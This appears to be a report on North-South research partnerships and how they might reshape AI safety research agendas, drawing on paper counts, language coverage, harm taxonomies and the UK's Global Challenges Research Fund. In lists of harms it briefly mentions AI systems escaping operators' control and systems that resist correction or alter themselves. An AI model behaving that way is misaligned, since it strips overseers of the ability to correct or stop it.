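# North-South research partnerships and the choice of risks in AI safety research

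## What North-South research partnerships are and why they might change AI safety research

A North-South research partnership is a research project, network or programme that institutions in the Global North and the Global South run jointly. "Global North" means the richer, industrialised countries, and "Global South" means the poorer or formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Neither is a single bloc, and a researcher can have ties to both. Bradley (2006) pointed out in *North-South Research Partnerships* that many researchers from developing countries trained in the North and work there. Health, farming and development researchers have worked in such partnerships for decades, partly in the hope that people who live closer to a problem will ask better questions about it.

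AI safety research is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. People in the field disagree about which harms it should cover. Some work almost entirely on catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control. Others would include bad advice from a chatbot in a clinic, or the working conditions of people who label training data. Partnerships with Southern institutions might change which of these harms researchers study. They might also change which languages researchers use in tests and which deployment settings they consider, meaning the places, institutions and users among which a system works.

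### Forms and history

Bradley used "partnership" for almost any arrangement that links Northern and Southern researchers, and sorted these arrangements into six structures. In a joint project, named teams work together on one study. Twinning pairs two institutions, as when Statistics Sweden worked with the National Statistical Centre of Laos. Institution building funds the South's own research organisations, while a capacity-building partnership trains people and may involve no research. Bradley also counted university chairs, which bring Southern scholars to Northern universities, and formal or informal networks. Programmes often mix several of these structures. The structure affects the choice of topics because someone has to choose a research question for a joint project, while a twinning or training scheme can strengthen a Southern institution for years without addressing one.

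The idea of North-South research partnerships is about fifty years old. *Envisioning an equitable future for research across the North-South Divide* (Ordóñez Llanos, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) traces talk of "new partnerships" to a 1972 conference of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In 1975 a contributor to the *International Social Science Journal*, cited by Bradley, found existing collaboration "inadequate and sometimes counter-productive" and wanted Southern researchers to share in funding decisions. Donors in the 1970s and 1980s put much of their money into infrastructure for Southern institutes. Much of the early interest was in agriculture. Health partnerships, several of them on HIV, spread from the 1980s, and interest in science and technology grew from the mid-1990s.

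Switzerland produced one of the best-known attempts to write rules for North-South research partnerships. According to *A Short History of the KFPE 1994–2019* (Hofmänner, 2020), a 1989 symposium in Fribourg led to a national strategy in 1993 and, in 1994, to the Commission for Research Partnerships with Developing Countries, known by its German initials as the KFPE. At the commission's 1996 conference, which drew 400 people from 66 countries, representatives of developing countries called for a code of conduct. The KFPE published the code, which has eleven principles, in its *Guidelines for Research in Partnership with Developing Countries* (1998).

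The first principle is "Decide on the objectives together". The commission reasoned that the Northern partner often has the idea, and that if it arrives with a finished project, the other partners can hardly work their own needs into it. It therefore advised anyone with an idea to take it to the prospective partner as soon as possible. The first question on the accompanying checklist for applicants and funders is who originally proposed the project. Another principle is that putting in more money should not give a partner more say in decisions.

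Readers of the draft objected repeatedly that the principles would be hard to apply in practice, and some pointed to donors' attitudes. The commission conceded that the principles were ideals. The principles also deal mostly with what happens once somebody has a project in mind. They cover much less about upstream decisions, which are the choices a funder makes about themes, eligibility, budget and criteria of merit before a call for proposals opens. *Rethinking Research Impact through Principles for Fair and Equitable Partnerships* holds that people living and working in the South should influence funding schemes as well as the research itself.

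New editions of the Swiss guide came out in 2012, 2018 and 2025. According to GRP Alliance's *About this Guide* (2025), about 150 people took part in workshops for the latest revision, and researchers at the University of Bern, with their international network, analysed the older editions from the viewpoint of Southern partners. The KFPE has become the Swiss Alliance for Global Research Partnerships, and the eleven principles are now six. The first principle, now worded "Set the agenda together", has hardly changed in 27 years. That may mean that the commission got it right in 1998, or that people still don't set the agenda together.

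### How donors shape agendas, and why researchers go along

Megan Bradley's 2006 review for Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a large public funder of such work, collected several accounts of Northern influence over research topics. Some of that influence is open. A commission reporting to Danida, the Danish aid agency, said that researchers Danida funds owe it specific policy advice. Pamela Scholey, writing about research on peacebuilding, argued that Northern policy concerns dominate the agenda at the expense of the immediate problems of communities in armed conflict. In health, a small study of European researchers with Southern partners found that Northern partners had initiated most collaborations. The same researchers reported few cultural conflicts or disputes over authorship, so a partnership can run smoothly even when only one side proposed the topic.

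Bradley's review left open why researchers enter partnerships that do not match their own priorities. *On the agenda* (Bradley, 2008) examines this question by looking at what donors do and at what Southern researchers want, what gets in their way and how they push back. Money is much of the reason. *Building Partnerships of Equals* (Dodson, 2017), a study of eleven programmes for a group of British research funders, names access to funding as the main reason to partner, along with the chance to do interesting science. In some places a Northern partner is the only route to a grant, which produces partnerships that are "forced rather than volunteered". A link with a prominent foreign university can also give some protection to a researcher who works on a sensitive subject in a country at war or close to it.

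Ordóñez Llanos and colleagues held separate inquiries in the South and the North so that Southern researchers could talk freely. They found two further pressures. Universities reward publication in international journals, so researchers join projects likely to produce such publications even when they think the subject matters little at home. Some institutes also deliberately avoid challenging a funder, because a reputation for being difficult could force them to close. Arjan de Haan of IDRC adds that aid procurement practices and a preference for prestigious Northern institutions leave Southern researchers with little influence on decisions.

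This is not simple coercion. In a passage that Dodson reproduces, Bradley reports that many Southern interviewees rejected the idea that their views should automatically prevail. They thought that Northern colleagues, and the taxpayers who fund the work, also had legitimate interests. Bradley still concludes cautiously that strong Southern organisations get the most out of collaboration, and that partnership is not necessarily the best way to advance an agenda that starts from Southern priorities.

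Any argument for partnerships has to show why they are better than the obvious alternative, which is to fund Southern institutions directly. The comparison matters because foreign collaboration can dominate a country's research. In Senegal, more than 95% of scientific publications in 2006 had foreign co-authors, and a single French institute was involved in over 40% of them. Jacques Gaillard, whom Dodson cites, wondered whether the national science system was disappearing amid so much collaboration.

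### What the guidelines cover

By 2021 there was plenty of advice on how to run a good research partnership. Voller, Schellenberg and colleagues (2022), in *What makes working together work?*, searched three academic databases and Google, found 22 sets of guidelines and coded them by topic. Eighteen of the 22 covered roles and ways of working, and 15 covered strengthening research capacity. Only half covered setting the agenda and designing the study.

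Ten of the 22 guidelines drew mostly or entirely on Northern participants, and two mostly or entirely on Southern ones; for seven the balance was unclear. The review covered only English-language publications, which may exaggerate the imbalance. None of the guidelines offered separate advice to Northern and Southern partners, although the two have very different amounts of money and power.

Voller and colleagues found little evidence on whether anyone follows the guidelines, and little discussion of whether fairer partnerships produce better research. Ordóñez Llanos and colleagues reported much the same gap two years later. This literature is therefore good evidence of what people think a partnership should be, but weak evidence of what partnerships do. Finding that out requires looking at particular programmes, such as Britain's Global Challenges Research Fund, which had its own evaluation.

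According to studies that Voller and colleagues draw on for background, some Northern teams name a Southern collaborator because the funding call requires one, and invite that person in only after settling the direction of the work. The Southern partner may then do little but fieldwork, a pattern that some scholars call "subordinate integration". Landau's *Communities of Knowledge or the Tyrannies of Partnership* describes a related imbalance in refugee studies, where Northern researchers have the luxury of turning data from policy projects into scholarship.

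### The argument for trying it in AI safety

The case for partnerships as a corrective to the AI safety agenda has four steps:

1. Safety research involves value judgements.
2. The people who now make those judgements are unrepresentative of the people whom AI affects.
3. Partnerships change who makes the judgements.
4. Different people choose different questions.

The claim about value judgements is philosophical and the easiest to defend. Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot is safe enough for a clinic. The team has to decide which mistakes to look for and how many wrong answers in a thousand are too many. It also has to weigh a missed emergency against a needless referral, which may mean a long bus ride and a day's lost wages for the patient. The team can measure how often each error occurs, but it has to make a value judgement about how bad each one is.

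The other three steps are empirical. Whether the field is unrepresentative can largely be settled by counting authors, institutions and funders. The development literature casts doubt on whether partnerships change who decides, since a project can add people without giving them any say over its topic. The claim that different people choose different questions is probably the hardest to test. Researchers in Nairobi and London differ not only in where they live but also in who pays them, what they studied and which journals their universities reward, and any of these could explain a difference in topics. The difference might also be small if the Nairobi researchers took their doctorates in London.

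Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, gives the best-known reason to expect that the mix of people matters. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Longino argued that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. An archaeologist who assumes that men's hunting drove human evolution will see a chipped stone as a hunting tool, while one who gives that role to women's gathering may see the same stone as a tool for preparing plants. Such assumptions can carry social values, and nobody notices them when everybody shares them. Longino concluded that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals, and that it depends on criticism from people who start from different assumptions.

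Longino attached conditions to this. A scientific community needs public places for criticism and shared standards for judging it. It must also change its views in response, and its members must have fairly equal intellectual authority. Under the last condition, a Southern team that collects data but lacks the authority to dispute the research question does not supply the criticism Longino had in mind.

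Longino's argument does not fully support the case for partnerships. Longino wrote mainly about how scientists test and accept hypotheses, and less about how they choose topics. The argument also relies on diversity of assumptions, and researchers from different countries can share the same assumptions. It gives a reason to expect step four to hold, but no evidence that it does.

Even if all four steps hold, they show only that the agenda would change. Calling that change a correction also requires judging that the new questions are worth the time and money they would take from the old ones.

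### Four tests and a list of harms

A list of participants is not enough to judge whether a research agenda has changed. The four tests and the list of harms below were developed for this report.

1. Entry: researchers take up a topic that they were not already studying.
2. Resources: money, staff time or computing power moves to that topic.
3. Control: Southern partners help to choose the topic before anyone fixes it and its budget. A list of questions that all partners choose in this way is a co-produced agenda.
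4. Uptake: the people who build or test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) use the results.

A partnership can pass any one of these tests and fail the rest. A workshop report full of new topics passes only on entry. If a funder in London spent heavily on a new Southern topic without consulting anyone in the South, the partnership would pass on entry and resources but fail on control.

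For sorting agendas by subject, the list has eight kinds of harm:

- misuse for mass harm, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks
- loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot stop or correct them
- failures in particular languages, where a model is less accurate or easier to misuse than it is in English
- errors in public services, such as health care, schooling, welfare and policing
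- manipulation of information, including election propaganda and faked recordings
- labour harms, from lost jobs to the treatment of data workers
- concentration of power in a few companies or governments
- environmental cost, chiefly the electricity, water and minerals that AI uses

The categories overlap, and their order is not a ranking. They help to distinguish studying a new harm from testing for a familiar one in another language. For example, researchers who test whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent might repeat the test in Swahili. That may be very useful work, but it is a smaller change of agenda than a new study of welfare errors would be.

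### An invented example

Suppose a British AI lab and a university in Nairobi test a chatbot that uses a frontier model to advise pregnant women. The partners, sums and results in this example are made up.

In one version, the British lab wins a £500,000 grant to find out how often the chatbot recommends a wrong dose of medicine, a subject on which it has already published in English. It then pays the Nairobi team £50,000 as a subcontractor to translate the test questions into Swahili and label the answers. The lab has good contacts at the company that built the model, and the company adds the Swahili questions to the tests it runs before each release.

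In the other version, the two teams meet before they apply for the same grant, and they bring in midwives. The midwives worry more about delay than about doses. Women describe heavy bleeding, or a severe headache with blurred vision, in text messages that mix Swahili, English and Nairobi slang, and the chatbot may not recognise an emergency. The teams spend £250,000 studying this problem in Nairobi. Kenya's health ministry changes its advice to clinics as a result, but the company that built the model does nothing.

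| Test | Nairobi team as subcontractor | Jointly chosen question |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Partial: a new language, but the lab's existing topic | Pass: missed emergencies in mixed-language messages |
| Resources | Weak: a tenth of the grant, for translation and labelling | Pass: half the grant |
| Control | Fail: the lab fixed the question and budget first | Partial: the teams chose the question, but the funder had already limited the call to health chatbots |
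| Uptake | Pass: the company uses the Swahili questions | Fail: the ministry acts, the company does not |

The jointly chosen project does better on three tests and worse on the fourth, uptake. That pattern seems quite plausible outside the example, because a lab that picks its questions alone may well pick ones that its industry contacts already want answered. The uptake test is deliberately narrow, covering only whether the people who build and test frontier models change what they look for. The project fails that test even though Kenyan women may gain more from the ministry's new advice than from a few hundred extra test questions at a foreign company.

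## Who does AI safety research, in which languages, and on which harms

The case for partnerships assumes that the people who set the AI safety agenda are unrepresentative of the people AI affects. Counts of published papers can test part of that assumption, but they give rather different results because each group that counts defines a safety paper differently.

### Counts by country

The largest count by country is the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, a page in an online almanac from a data project linked to Georgetown University. It covers articles published between 2019 and 2024, and credits an article to a country if at least one author works for an organisation there. These are the six countries with the most articles:

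| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Share of most-cited articles | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | 1,481% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 4% | 137% |

No African or Latin American country is in the top ten on either measure. Beyond that, how well the South does depends largely on whether China is counted as part of it. China is the second-largest producer in the world, and without it, India is the only Southern country in the top ten by number of articles.

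India's output grew nearly sixteenfold in five years, but only about 4% of its articles are among the most cited, compared with about 14% of American and Chinese ones. This is probably not because the Indian papers are newer, since the Observatory compares each article with others from the same year. Citations may reflect prestige and contacts as much as quality. Even so, a partnership whose papers nobody cites will struggle to influence what others study.

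The Emerging Technology Observatory defines safety very broadly. Its *Still a drop in the bucket*, a commentary on an earlier edition, explains that researchers trained a machine-learning model to find everything "in the ballpark" of safety, security and related concerns. They warn that the model sometimes picks up articles that do not belong. They also searched only articles with English titles and abstracts, which leaves out work published solely in Chinese and presumably much in Spanish, Portuguese and French.

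The American share of articles is 30% in the earlier edition, which covers 2018 to 2023, and 21% in the newer one, but it probably did not collapse between the two. Thirty per cent of the earlier edition's 45,000 articles is about 13,500, which is more than the American total in the newer edition, even though the newer edition covers a period when more articles were published. The underlying data or the classifier must have changed, so the two shares do not show a trend.

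Counts of AI safety papers by country can depend heavily on how papers are classified and selected. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* groups safety with fairness, privacy, environmental sustainability and several other properties under the label "responsible AI". CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*, a news summary of the Index, gives the number of responsible AI papers at selected AI conferences. The United States led China by 788 to 322 in 2024, and China led by 812 to 394 in 2025. The American total halved in a year while the subject was growing, and the Index's selection of papers may be part of the reason.

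Widening the definition further to include research on bias and fairness does not bring in many more Southern authors. Critics of the safety field often point to this research as the place where people take everyday harms seriously. *Whose fairness?* (2026) finds the Global South substantially under-represented in this research too. Authors in the United States account for 55.4% of authorship in general work on fairness and reducing bias.

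Narrower counts give more information about topics than about countries. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences by their titles and abstracts. The model labelled a paper "AI safety" only if it dealt with frontier models or with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. It gave 2,328 papers that label, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

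The post lists organisations but has no breakdown by country. The three that led the most papers were MATS, an American training programme, Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and the laboratory Google DeepMind. Among charitable funders, the American organisation Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next largest appears in ten. The search covered only a prepared list of safety organisations and funders, so it would have missed an African institute not on the list. It also found that most of the growth comes from outside the list, and only 150 of 954 safety papers in 2026 had a link to any organisation or funder on it. To influence safety research, a partnership may therefore need to reach ordinary computer science departments as well as the well-known safety groups.

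### Languages studied

The main source on languages is *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), which reviews nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 on the safety of large language models. The publications came from major conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for research on language and computing.

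The gap between English and other languages grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Even languages with plenty of digital text received little attention. Researchers rarely studied a language other than English on its own and usually included it in a multilingual comparison. Such a comparison can show that a model does worse in Swahili than in English, but it is a poor way to discover what Swahili speakers would consider harmful. Among the papers that studied only English, 50.6% never named the language.

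In a fast-growing field, a gap measured in papers tends to widen even if the proportions stay the same, so the figures show that growth has not closed the gap, but not that other languages are losing share. The choice of conferences may also make the field look less focused on English than it is. Computational linguists have more reason than most researchers to care about other languages, and safety papers at general machine-learning conferences could easily focus on English even more.

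*SafetyPrompts* (2024) had already found the same dominance of English in openly available datasets for testing and improving model safety. It also found that few of the evaluation sets resembled how people use chatbots.

The most useful update is *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records. Low-resource languages have little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models. The team works at institutions in Cameroon, Nigeria, South Africa, Europe and the United States. They found a growing number of safety tests for South and Southeast Asian languages, some written by native speakers around local concerns, but far fewer for African languages. One of the African tests checks whether models still refuse harmful requests in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Another, UbuntuGuard, is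 the first African safety benchmark (a standard test) based on policies.

Lemofouet and colleagues report that translation from English remains the most common way to build such datasets, although it can change the meaning of a harmful request. They excluded studies of English alone, so their review cannot show whether English has become less dominant since 2024. They also considered only publications written in English and may therefore have missed local work in French, Arabic or Portuguese.

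### Three meanings of "Anglophone"

People who call AI safety research Anglophone may have any of three things in mind:

- English as the working language, in which researchers write and publish
- English as the language tested, in which they question a model
- the concerns of English-speaking institutions, which decide what to test for

Where researchers work, which languages they use and test, and which harms they study often go together, but they need not. Lemofouet and colleagues wrote about Hausa and Yoruba, and many of them work in Africa, so their review is Anglophone only in that it is written in English. A Nairobi team might test an English-language loan app because Kenyan borrowers complain about it.

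An opposite example comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers testing in more languages whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or with serious cyberattacks. It recognises that the same output may be dangerous in one setting and low-risk in another. But the companies had already chosen those risks, and adding languages does not change that choice.

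Adding a language can still matter a lot to the people who speak it, regardless of who chose the list of harms. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes developers in the South who take a model "off the shelf", with safety filters designed in English, and offer it to users who mix Hindi and English in one message. Those users need filters that work for them.

Working language seems the least serious of the three, since a shared language lets researchers in Kampala and São Paulo read each other's work, but it can indirectly affect which concerns they choose. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, is skewed toward English-language media and well-publicised events. A researcher who picks topics from that database will see fewer failures in places that English-language reporters seldom cover. "Anglophone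 framing" is a useful name for defining risks, writing tests and judging severity from English-language material and the concerns of English-speaking institutions.

### Which harms the papers cover

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, asked what safety researchers had actually worked on. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, added papers by following citations from eleven influential works, and ended up with 383. They then sorted the papers into eight types of risk. From most to least common, these were:

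1. noise and outliers, such as blurred images or wrongly labelled data
2. lack of monitoring, including systems whose workings nobody can inspect
3. system misspecification, where designers misunderstand what a system needs to do
4. lack of control enforcement, including goals that conflict with human preferences
5. unsafe exploration, where a system does damage while learning by trial and error
6. adversarial attacks, or inputs designed to make a system fail
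7. non-stationary distributions, where the world changes after training
8. undesirable behaviour, including systems that resist correction or alter themselves

Papers that directly discuss human extinction fall in the smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is much broader than its reputation and resembles older engineering work on making aircraft and power stations safe.

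Their method probably exaggerates that breadth somewhat. The search terms included "robust", a common word in statistics and engineering, which would bring in many papers about noisy data. The search also left out most preprints and all online forums, where much work on severe risks first appears. It ended in 2023, before the rapid growth shown in the conference counts.

The review excluded papers whose contribution was specific to a very particular application and offered no general lesson. A study of one chatbot in one district hospital could easily be excluded under this rule, even if it found serious errors. Reviews that look for general methods will tend to overlook research on particular deployment settings, which includes much of the work Southern partners might want to do.

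The eight types are also ways for a system to fail, and most don't specify who gets hurt. Noisy data, for example, might cause a wrong diagnosis or a badly sorted photo album. The 2026 conference count is similar, in that even researchers motivated by catastrophe mostly study techniques. Its largest category is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with 657 papers. The next largest are training methods meant to give models the aims their makers want (457) and resistance to adversarial attacks (298). Only 55 papers are mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities, and three are mainly about biological risk.

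In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) tried to measure whether papers mention harm to people by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They defined safety narrowly as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By that definition, safety grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that directly affect society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

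Part of the contrast comes from the definitions. Each paper had to go into one class, and Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. A paper about a racist chatbot would almost automatically count as ethics. But the definition of safety still allowed a paper about misuse to mention who might suffer. The low figure suggests that few do, at least in their abstracts.

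### What should "safety" include?

Several writers argue that the field's priorities reflect Northern circumstances. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) do so in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They argue that the main AI risks in the South today come less from the failures that Northern safety work emphasises than from "extraction, exclusion, or marginalization". They mean, for example, poorly paid workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who label violent material so that AI systems can learn to recognise it.

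Anthony and colleagues also describe a system that did not fit its setting. Tanzania's government wanted AI to help decide which roads to repair. Existing algorithms had been trained on smooth American and European roads, but more than 95% of Tanzania's roads are partly paved dirt, so the government and a group of scientists had to label local images and train a new system.

Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, goes further back along the supply chain, listing neglected harms that include mining for minerals, water use and electronic waste, foreign ownership of cables and data centres, and companies testing products where legal protection is weak. Png's examples include Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that used its election analytics in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies. Png also describes a "paradox of participation", in which institutions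 invite Southern representatives while money and control over the agenda stay where they were. Development researchers had made much the same complaint about partnerships.

In *A new writing series*, which opened a set of commentaries from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Okolo (2025) argued that safety discussions favour "abstract future scenarios" over present harms to marginalised communities. Okolo proposed that benchmarks draw on West African, Brazilian and Thai examinations as well as American ones.

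All three texts come from Northern institutions and rest on examples and expert discussion. None measures how people in the South rank these harms. People in the South also disagree with one another. Png cites a Kenyan identity scheme that the government promoted and that two rights groups, one representing the Nubian minority, challenged in court.

Setting these texts beside the reviews of published research, and sorting both roughly by the common list of harms, gives this picture:

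| Harm | In reviews of safety papers | In the critics' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for mass harm | Central to the narrow definitions, though few papers study it directly | Little discussed |
| Loss of control | Central to the narrow definitions; a motive for much technical work | Little discussed, except as an overemphasis |
| Failures in particular languages | A small and growing body of work | Prominent in Okolo |
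| Errors in public services | Mostly indirect, through work on reliability | Imported systems that do not fit local conditions |
| Manipulation of information | No category of its own | Election analytics, in Png |
| Labour harms | No category of its own | Data workers, in Png and in Anthony and colleagues |
| Concentration of power | No category of its own | Dependence on a few foreign companies |
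| Environmental cost | No category of its own | Mining, water and waste, in Png |

Others argue that the field should centre on severe risks from advanced systems, usually starting from the scale of those risks. Silva and Oduro, who reject this view, quote two of its best-known defenders. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that extinction was not in the very distant future and that, once it happened, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said the possibility that digital intelligence will replace humans as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

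The reasoning is sound but leaves some questions open. If a catastrophe would destroy everything else that people care about, even a modest chance of it deserves a lot of research. How much depends on the size of that chance and on whether research done now would reduce it, which is where the two sides really disagree. The argument is also more about which harms to study first than about what "safety" means, since a harm can be a lower priority and still be a safety problem.

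A more practical reason to define safety narrowly is that a broad definition can hide the neglect of severe risks. The conference count includes only 55 papers on dangerous capabilities, which suggests that these risks get little attention. A funder who saw only the total in the Observatory's almanac, which lists tens of thousands of safety articles, might think they get plenty. Research on discrimination has its own conferences and would continue under the name of ethics if safety were defined narrowly. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, some people in the field criticised the widening of "safety" to include such subjects, while others welcomed it.

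The name matters partly because money and rules depend on it. Silva and Oduro point to the safety frameworks in which leading AI companies set out what would make them restrict a model. Most focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and do not include discrimination as a reason to restrict a model; NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) likewise argues that the mandates of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, cover frontier risks but leave no one to assess systems already in use across the South. If that is right, calling welfare errors "ethics" still lets researchers publish on them but keeps the problem from reaching the people with access to frontier models.

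Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a broad field for other reasons. They worry that a focus on extinction puts off researchers who do not share that concern, misleads the public about what safety work involves, and makes people who doubt the forecasts resist sensible precautions. They do not want less work on extinction. Their broader field might not satisfy Png, because its breadth comes mostly from engineering problems such as noisy data. Making image classifiers more reliable, for example, does not address the harms of cobalt mining.

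The definition also affects what counts as a new topic for a partnership. If Kenyan and British researchers studied an AI system that wrongly refuses welfare payments, the subject would be new mainly to the people who test frontier models, whose habits the partnership would have to change. Ethics researchers have examined comparable failures for years, including an American health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care.

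## The UK's Global Challenges Research Fund: who chose the topics

The British government announced the Global Challenges Research Fund (GCRF) in late 2015, promising £1.5 billion for research on problems facing developing countries and counting the money as foreign aid. The business ministry oversaw the fund but left most of the spending to 17 British research funders, including the Medical Research Council, the British Academy and the UK Space Agency. Nine of the 17 belong to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body formed in 2018. UKRI took the lead on partnerships.

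The fund was meant partly to strengthen Britain's standing in development research and to draw in researchers who had never thought of their work as relevant to development. Its 2017 strategy also made partnership a principle, on the grounds that research is more relevant and more likely to be used when Southern partners help to design it.

### The fairness review

*Global Challenges Research Fund Evaluation* (Izzi, Murray and Sullivan, 2021), a review of how fairly the fund treated its Southern partners, is the best evidence on what became of that principle. The reviewers read 418 documents, including the papers for 69 funding calls, and interviewed investigators from 48 projects. The summary gives the number of investigators as 113, but the main text gives 116, of whom 72 worked in the North and 44 in the South.

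The reviewers drew 22 of the projects from a random sample spread across countries and themes, and picked the other 26 because they seemed likely to offer good practice or useful lessons. Some interviews took place in groups, where a junior Southern researcher might not want to criticise the British professor leading the project. The hand-picked projects and group interviews probably make the fund look fairer than it was, so the review's critical findings deserve some extra weight.

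### From theme to payment

People in Britain had usually made several decisions about a GCRF grant before a Southern researcher first heard of it. They chose the themes first. The fund sorted its work into broad "challenge areas" based on the United Nations' development goals, and a Strategic Advisory Group advised on which topics to prioritise. Only one member of that group worked at a Southern institution, the Malawi office of the African Institute for Development Policy. The 17 funders then made the detailed choices. Izzi and colleagues found limited evidence that Southern views had shaped the priorities or the design of funding calls, which fits Bradley's older account of donor influence.

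They also had little opportunity to look for such evidence. To save the funders' time, the evaluation limited most of them to a single interview, which covered the questions of three separate reviews. Izzi and colleagues acknowledge that this limited what they could learn about agenda-setting. Still, the finding is consistent with earlier advice to funders. In 2017 Dodson listed ten ways funders could make partnerships more equal, with inclusive agenda-setting first. A 2018 evaluation of the GCRF recommended that British funders design calls together with Southern partners.

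The Medical Research Council gave researchers in the global South a larger role than most funders did. Of the 27 members of the board that allocated its GCRF money, 11 worked at institutions in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

After choosing a theme, a funder writes a call, which sets out who may apply and for what. Many GCRF calls accepted only lead applicants based in Britain. Of the 69 calls that Izzi and colleagues examined, 20 were open to Southern lead applicants or reserved for them. They could not get a full list of calls, so the proportion is only a rough guide. One of the 20 funded networks whose directors had to work in a developing country and whose members would advise on the fund's future strategy. UKRI warned that this eligibility rule set no precedent for later calls.

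Short deadlines did the most damage at the proposal stage. Teams from 11 projects complained about them, and several investigators said they could not have applied if the partners had not already known each other. Thirty-four of the 48 projects had grown out of existing relationships. One interviewee described British academics phoning Southern academics more or less at random to add them to a bid.

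Even when the idea came from the South, Northern partners wrote the application, because they knew the system and could do it faster. The name at the top of a proposal therefore does not always show who thought of the question. Some Southern ideas must have gone into British-led bids, though Izzi and colleagues do not say how many.

Southern researchers gained the most influence in the selection of proposals. UKRI set up a college of about 300 peer reviewers, 90% of them from countries eligible for aid, and most of the other funders also brought in Southern reviewers or panel members. This lets Southern experts stop bad projects. A reviewer in Dhaka, for instance, can turn down a proposal that misunderstands Bangladesh, but can only choose among the proposals submitted.

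Payment rules can influence the choice of topic because they affect who can join a project. The fund covered the full cost of Southern partners' work, compared with 80% for British institutions, but it usually paid in arrears, so partners had to spend their own money first and claim it back. British checks on partners' finances and management delayed some projects and shut out some community organisations. According to a ministry official, some researchers at smaller institutions worked as consultants instead of co-investigators so that their employers could avoid the checks. As consultants, they presumably had less say over the research question.

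These rules and the habit of returning to familiar partners favoured large universities that already had foreign grants. Institutions in South Africa, India, Kenya and Uganda accounted for 32% of the partnerships in UKRI's GCRF projects, while 307 of the 761 Southern institutions involved had just one researcher on one project.

### Where Southern partners had more say

The fund's Interdisciplinary Hubs did much better. These 12 programmes were each worth between £13 million and £20 million over five years and worked on problems such as water security and health in informal settlements. Izzi and colleagues looked at four of them. Before applying, each Hub held a workshop of several days for people from every partner organisation to write the proposal. In several Hubs, Southern partners also attended the funder's interview. One Hub later introduced a rotating chair after surveying its partners.

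British institutions led all four, and the partners met only after a funder had decided to create Hubs. Within those limits, Southern researchers helped shape the question before the budget was final. Fully funding all 12 Hubs would have used between 10% and 16% of the £1.5 billion.

A smaller British Academy project on the sexual harassment of young women at work in Bangladesh and Uganda went further in that its Southern partners proposed some of the methods and young people in each country were to choose the specific questions for study there. The Academy had already set the general subject through a call on "Youth Futures".

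The African Research Universities Alliance (ARUA), a network of 16 universities in nine countries, probably came closest to controlling an agenda. In a £20 million programme with UKRI, each of the network's 13 research centres received £600,000. A fifth of each award was for studies to identify African problems that research could help with. The centres could then apply for up to £2 million to do the research. A joint board, co-chaired by ARUA's secretary-general, approved the work and the funding. *Maximising the value of international research & innovation funds*, by the consultancy Itad, now recommends this sort of arrangement to funders, with all partners represented in decision-making bodies.

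The programme made up little more than 1% of the fund. Six of the 16 universities are in South Africa, and only one is in a French-speaking country. Izzi and colleagues interviewed the programme's leaders on both sides, who were happy with it, but did not interview the researchers at the centres.

A fellowship scheme run by the Royal Society and the African Academy of Sciences let early-career African scientists propose their own projects, as long as they were in the natural sciences and fitted the fund's challenge areas. Of the 23 fellowships in the first round, 15 went to South African universities. In the first call, the organisers gave most weight to scientific excellence, which favours places that already have good laboratories. They later gave more weight to building research capacity elsewhere.

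Researchers can also choose a locally useful topic without giving anyone local much control over it. Vogel, Sword-Daniels and Guthrie (2022), in *Synthesis Report of evidence on integration of relevance, fairness, gender, poverty*, compared a sample of projects with national and regional priorities that the evaluators had identified separately. Most projects matched those priorities, but few teams had formally assessed local needs, and most relied on what they and their contacts already knew. In Ethiopia, several projects worked on food security without coordinating with each other.

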